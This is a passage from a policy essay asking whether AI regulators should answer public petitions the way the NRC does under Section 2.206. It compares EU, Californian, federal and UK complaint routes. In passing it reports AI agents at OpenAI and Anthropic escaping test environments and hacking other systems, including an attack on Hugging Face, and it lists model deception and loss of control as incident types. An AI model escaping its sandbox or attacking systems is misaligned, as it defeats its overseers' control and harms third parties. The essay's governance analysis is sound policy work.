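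A good complaint could therefore have serious consequences. Outsiders could never examine a model this closely, so the most useful thing they can do is give the Commission a reason to look. But the rules let them do this formally only if they are customers building on the model.

### Did the final Act give complainants leverage?

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) criticised the first draft of the Act for giving people affected by AI systems no right to complain to an authority. Only those with obligations under the draft, mainly companies, could challenge a regulator's decisions. The paper argued that the draft therefore lacked a "bottom-up force to hold regulators to account for weak enforcement". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected enforcement to be even weaker than under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the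 EU's privacy law, which was already known for slow enforcement.

The comparison with the GDPR is useful because that law lets people take a data protection authority to court over its handling of their complaint. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Irish authority in 2013 about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The authority refused to investigate. Schrems challenged the refusal in court, and in 2015 the EU's top court struck down the agreement behind the transfers.

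The final Act fixed part of the problem by adding the missing right to complain, in Article 85, and by letting approved consumer organisations bring collective lawsuits against companies that break the Act. But Article 85 adds less than it seems to, because it refers back to EU product law, which, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had noted, already required authorities to consider complaints like any other source of information. Complainants still have no specific right to sue an authority that ignores them.

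The European Commission's official explanation, in *Recital 170*, is that EU and national law already offer effective remedies to people whose rights AI systems harm. That may be true for a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool, but it is less convincing for someone worried about a model that has not yet hurt anyone, because that person has no injury to take to court. People can also complain to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission handled a case, but the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act.

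The final Act therefore includes the right of complaint that the scholars found missing from the draft, but their criticism that the public has little leverage over regulators still largely applies. It is too early to judge their forecast of weak enforcement because the Commission has had its powers over model developers for only four months.

### Incident reports in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Only the state's attorney general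 can sue for the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and a member of the public who reports an incident cannot make either office act.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create a similar channel nationally. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set up a confidential way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. Like the California office, the Under Secretary would have to review each report from a developer but could leave the public's reports unread. The bill has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

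The official figures could also leave out reports from the public that staff never opened. The Under Secretary would publish no details of individual cases, and would send Congress and the President an annual summary covering only the incidents that the Under Secretary had reviewed.

Under the bill, state attorneys general could also opt in to receive those reports. They could then sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or for an order making the developer comply, but would have to give way if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. A person whose report got no response from the federal government might therefore still get a state to act.

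The bill could also weaken California's system. It would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting and catastrophic-risk transparency obligations on developers. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, names SB 53 as a target. California might still accept reports from the public, but its attorney general might have fewer state rules to enforce.

Both channels are for reporting incidents, not violations. The bill defines a critical safety incident as theft of model weights or other unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows much greater danger. Someone who notices that a developer has skipped a test promised in its published safety plan has found a possible violation, but no incident has happened yet. Section 2.206 was written for enforcement requests, so a petitioner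 can raise such a problem before it causes an accident.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that an agency must perform from a right that a person can invoke, a distinction that fits both laws. It reports that North Carolina, for example, tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but specifies that this creates no enforceable right. The incident channels have the same limitation, because they may bring useful information to the government but give the person who supplies it no right to a response.

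### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies to most companies, including AI companies. Anyone can ask it to investigate, without using a special form. The FTC has no duty to answer, and the complainant does not become a party to any resulting case. A court would almost certainly decline to review a refusal, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Heckler v. Chaney*.

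This route can cover violations that the incident channels miss. If a developer publicly promises a safety test and then skips it, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. But the FTC would be judging whether the company misled people, not whether its model is safe.

### What complaints have led to

The best-known AI complaint to the FTC came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. On 30 March 2023 it asked the agency to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. In July the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a long demand for information about its data security and ChatGPT's false statements about people.

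The complaint preceded the investigation, but nobody has shown that it prompted the FTC to investigate. The FTC had other reasons to be interested, because OpenAI had disclosed in March that a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave the complaint. The FTC did not order the halt that the group wanted.

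In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. It said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published safety framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this and disputed the group's reading of the framework. No penalty over the allegation is publicly known. The law's channel for incident reports did not cover a dispute about whether a company had followed its safety plan, and only the attorney general could take the dispute to court.

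A complaint more clearly prompted a regulator to act in Greece, where the complainant could use the GDPR. In 2021 the digital rights group Homo Digitalis complained on a woman's behalf about Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The Greek data protection authority ruled on the complaint in July 2022, fining Clearview €20 million and ordering it to delete the data of people in Greece.

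The role of complaints in the 2026 inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI is much less clear. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

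Those disclosures are enough to explain the Commission's interest. A complaint from the public could also have contributed to either inquiry, but neither agency has said publicly that one did.

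## Would a 2.206-style petition work for AI?

The argument for giving an AI regulator its own version of the 2.206 petition runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators sometimes miss safety problems, or know about them and neglect them.
2. People outside the regulator sometimes see those problems.
3. Neglect costs a regulator more if it has to answer outsiders in public, with reasons.
4. So an AI regulator should have a duty to answer petitions.

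No published work appears to explicitly connect 2.206 petitions with AI, although broader comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them borrow theories or warnings rather than procedures. They use deterrence theory to describe rivalry between states, or cite failures such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Hatz argues that these looser uses can hold even if the two technologies differ greatly, but that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity. Some of the works treat the NRC as a possible blueprint because of its oversight powers and technical expertise.

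*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney et al., 2024) searched all US federal agencies for case studies that might help in designing AI regulation. The NRC ranked in the top 5% overall, but only in the 48th percentile for enforcement against powerful companies, a measure that counts fines on S&P 500 companies and ignores orders. The ranking is not an endorsement of any agency. Copying Section 2.206 would transfer a nuclear rule directly to AI, so the similarities between the two fields matter.

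### Does the argument hold?

There is good evidence beyond Indian Point that regulators miss problems. In the 2000s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, received thousands of complaints about General Motors cars with defective ignition switches. GM recalled the cars only in 2014, after at least 13 deaths. GM had withheld details for more than ten years, but critics thought the agency had enough evidence to act sooner, according to an Associated Press report in Claims Journal (2014). Nobody had filed a formal petition about the switches. An audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found that the agency's system for spotting defects was still incomplete.

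Outsiders have also noticed AI failures before the company responsible did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November. But Hugging Face was the victim, and an outsider who wasn't attacked would probably not have noticed.

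The claim that an agency faces consequences for neglect if it must answer publicly is weaker. A duty to give reasons works much better if someone can test them. The NRC gave Paul Blanch faulty reasons about the Indian Point pipeline and faced few consequences until the Inspector General investigated. The written answer helped then because it contained specific claims that investigators could check.

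Even if all of this is true, an AI regulator might not need to spend staff time on petitions, since there are other ways to use what outsiders know. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a court to restrain the companies without going through a regulator. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, which a 2.206 petition cannot. But private plaintiffs under that law must show they lost money or property, so a petition is more useful to someone who has spotted a danger but has not yet lost anything.

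### How AI differs from nuclear power

The NRC can suspend a reactor's licence, but AI developers in the United States hold no equivalent licence. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, but registration is not permission to operate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A petitioner would struggle to show that a model fails unpublished criteria.

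A petition process could work without licensing, though, as long as the regulator has some other binding power, such as the European Commission's power to keep a general-purpose model off the market. Section 2.206 itself covers other kinds of enforcement besides action against licences, and NHTSA can order recalls although carmakers need no licence from it to sell a model of car. But no regulator can recall an AI model whose weights people have already downloaded.

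The lack of binding safety standards is a bigger obstacle. A reactor's licence contains detailed conditions, so a petitioner can argue that the company broke one. The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer is its own safety framework, the published plan for managing its models' most serious risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in state bills and abroad, on making developers publish and implement such plans. California's SB 53 already makes it a violation for developers to break theirs. But ARI points out that no law requires the practices in a framework to be adequate, and says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

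A petitioner could therefore allege that a developer broke its framework, but not that the framework was too weak. The NRC would treat a complaint about weakness as a request for new rules, though for AI that complaint may often be the more important of the two.

Outsiders also see little of how companies develop models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices and testing before release. Gaikwad and colleagues note that a complaint has to name a system. Maryland publishes a list of 75 uses of AI and Connecticut a list of 31 systems, but no comparable public list covers the models that developers use only internally. That gap matters because experimental models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Even subpoenas may not produce the facts. California's attorney general alleges that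 OpenAI answered them with little more than public information and redacted messages.

Petitions would probably work better against dangerous behaviour in a public model than against failures inside a company, because anyone with an account can test a chatbot, repeat the result and attach the transcript to a petition. Members of the public have no similar way to test a reactor's cooling pump.

Speed is another problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. A petition filed that week would have reached a final decision in November if the regulator had met all of the NRC's timing goals. By then OpenAI had released newer models. The NRC dismissed the San Onofre petition because the plant had shut down, and an AI regulator could similarly dismiss many petitions that concerned only one model. A petition about a developer's testing practices would stay relevant for longer.

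### How many petitions could a regulator handle?

AI tools could make petitions much easier to write. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes an AI interface that would help people comment on draft regulations in terms an agency has to address. A similar tool could help someone without technical training write a good petition, but it could also make a baseless petition look as thorough as a sound one. *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier 2026) proposes a national complaint line for state attorneys general and warns that staff would need to vet submissions for fakes.

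Suppose an AI regulator received 1,000 petitions a year, about a hundred times as many as the NRC, and spent 150 hours on each. That would take 150,000 hours, or about 83 staff-years at 1,800 hours a year. By comparison, NHTSA's defects office had only 50 investigators in 2014. This estimate is closer to a bad case than a forecast, because 150 hours is a figure for demanding petitions.

If staff could reject 900 of the petitions in three hours each and spent 150 hours on each of the other 100, they would need 17,700 hours, or about ten staff-years. The workload depends mostly on how quickly the regulator can reject weak petitions, but a regulator that rejects petitions quickly can easily throw out a good one by mistake. The NRC rejected Blanch's petition before a full review.

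### A petition about a missing test

Suppose a developer's safety framework commits it to testing every new model, before release, for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer then releases a model with a safety report that gives no result for this test. A researcher petitions an AI regulator that has a procedure like the NRC's and the power to issue orders. She asks the regulator to suspend access to the model until the developer runs the test and publishes the result.

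The regulator would probably refuse to suspend access immediately, because a missing result does not show that the model is dangerous. It should still accept the petition for review. Anyone can check the framework and the safety report, and together they justify an inquiry unless staff have already looked into the matter.

The developer would then get a copy and could respond. Its response might look like OpenAI's when The Midas Project accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards. OpenAI said its framework required the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). It said this model lacked that autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's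 new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The researcher's petition could easily fail to produce an order and still achieve something. If the developer had run the test but left it out of the report, the regulator would deny the petition, and the public would learn that the test had taken place. If the developer ran the test only after receiving the petition, the regulator might record the request as granted in part without issuing an order. If the framework was ambiguous, the regulator might accept the developer's reading, but it would have to explain why, and later petitioners could hold other developers to that reading.

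This would improve on what happened in California, where the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Still, a 2.206-style process would not guarantee that anyone noticed if the developer gave the regulator an incomplete account of its tests.

A separate reviewer would help if the regulator's own staff had already approved the testing. Similar independence made the second Indian Point review more credible than the first. But a second team would take time to learn the case, and relatively few people understand frontier models well enough to do the review. Many of them work for the developers or used to, so finding independent reviewers could be difficult.

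### What other petition systems show

Other regulators already use some of the safeguards that Section 2.206 lacks.

| Procedure | Who may use it | Deadline for an answer | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC 2.206 petition | Anyone | None in the regulation | Written reasons, but courts almost always decline to review them |
| US vehicle-defect petition | Any interested person | 120 days | Published reasons, but courts presume they cannot review them |
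| US toxic-chemical petition | Anyone | 90 days | Published reasons, and the petitioner can sue |
| UK super-complaint | Consumer bodies chosen by the government | 90 days | Published reasons, but no special right to sue |

Vehicle-defect petitions show how little a deadline can achieve by itself. The U.S. Code gives NHTSA 120 days to grant or deny one. In 2014, the Associated Press found that the agency had missed the deadline on 12 of the 15 petitions drivers had filed since 2010. It faced no penalty for this. In March 2023, NHTSA received a petition alleging that the design of more than two million Teslas led drivers to press the wrong pedal. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026) reported the denial three years later.

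Courts offer petitioners little help when an agency refuses to act. NHTSA may consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning in court when it decides on a petition, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of agency action on the petition* (1995). *Heckler v. Chaney* established a presumption that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, and the D.C. Circuit applied it to a refusal in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), as GAO, Congress's audit office, explains.

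These petitions can work, though. In November 2009, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA to investigate fires in Jeep SUVs. NHTSA took more than nine months to open an investigation, which found 51 deaths in fires. Chrysler agreed to a recall in 2013 but maintained that the vehicles were no worse than comparable ones. The group's director said that at least 31 people had died since it filed the petition, so a faster response might have saved lives.

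A strictly enforced deadline would get the researcher an answer while people were still using the model. But an understaffed agency might meet it by denying petitions it had not properly examined. NHTSA says it often needs more than 120 days because most petitions contain too little data. A deadline could also favour developers if it let them go ahead when the evaluator ran out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised on these grounds a proposal for federal testing of models before release.

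A recent NHTSA case suggests that a regulator should also accept petitions for new rules, for situations where no standard exists. Kevin Clouse petitioned for an investigation of the emergency door releases in 2022 Tesla Model 3s. The agency refused, saying that "the issue is best addressed through the rulemaking process", but it granted a separate petition for a new standard on door releases, according to Electrek. If an AI regulator accepted only enforcement petitions, people who think a safety framework is too weak would have no way to petition for a stronger one.

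Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, gives petitioners far more power than Section 2.206 does. Anyone may ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to start making a rule about a chemical. If the EPA refuses, or does not answer within 90 days, the petitioner has 60 days to sue. When the petition asks for a new rule, the judge considers the evidence afresh instead of deferring to the agency, and the petitioner wins by showing that the chemical more likely than not presents an unreasonable risk.

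In November 2016, Food & Water Watch and other groups used Section 21 to ask the EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water, citing studies that linked fluoride to lower IQ in children. The EPA refused, and the groups sued in 2017. Judge Edward Chen held a trial in 2020, waited for a federal review of the science, and held another trial in 2024. That September he ruled that fluoridation at the usual US level posed an unreasonable risk, though he did not find with certainty that it harms people. He required the EPA to respond with some regulatory action but let the agency choose which. The EPA appealed in January 2025.

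No 2.206 petitioner could have won such a ruling. But the ruling took almost eight years, and a judge without scientific training had to decide a difficult question of toxicology. Lawsuits like this can also push an agency to work on a smaller risk before larger ones. Section 21 partly guards against that by letting the judge postpone action if the EPA lacks the resources and is already dealing with greater risks.

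The researcher's case would be simpler, because a court would mainly have to decide what the developer had promised and whether it had run the test. Section 2.206 gives courts nothing to enforce, so the AI law would have to add something, such as a duty for the regulator to investigate whenever a petition shows reasonable grounds to believe that a developer has broken its framework. But even a simple lawsuit could go on longer than the model is in use, and the regulator would have to spend time defending its refusals.

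Britain controls the number of complaints by limiting who can make them. Under section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002, government-designated consumer bodies can file a "super-complaint" about a feature of a market that seems to significantly harm consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days, though it may decide to do nothing. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice filed a super-complaint about payment protection insurance, which banks often sold to borrowers who did not need it or could never claim on it. The complaint led to a market study and then a full competition inquiry. Banks eventually repaid customers tens of billions of pounds, although much of that resulted from separate action by the financial regulator.

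A similar system for AI would make a flood of machine-written petitions much less likely, because a few organisations with technical staff would check the evidence first. But the government would decide which of its critics had a right to an answer, and the researcher would have to persuade an organisation with its own priorities to take up her case. Blanch would have had to do the same with his objections to the Indian Point pipeline.
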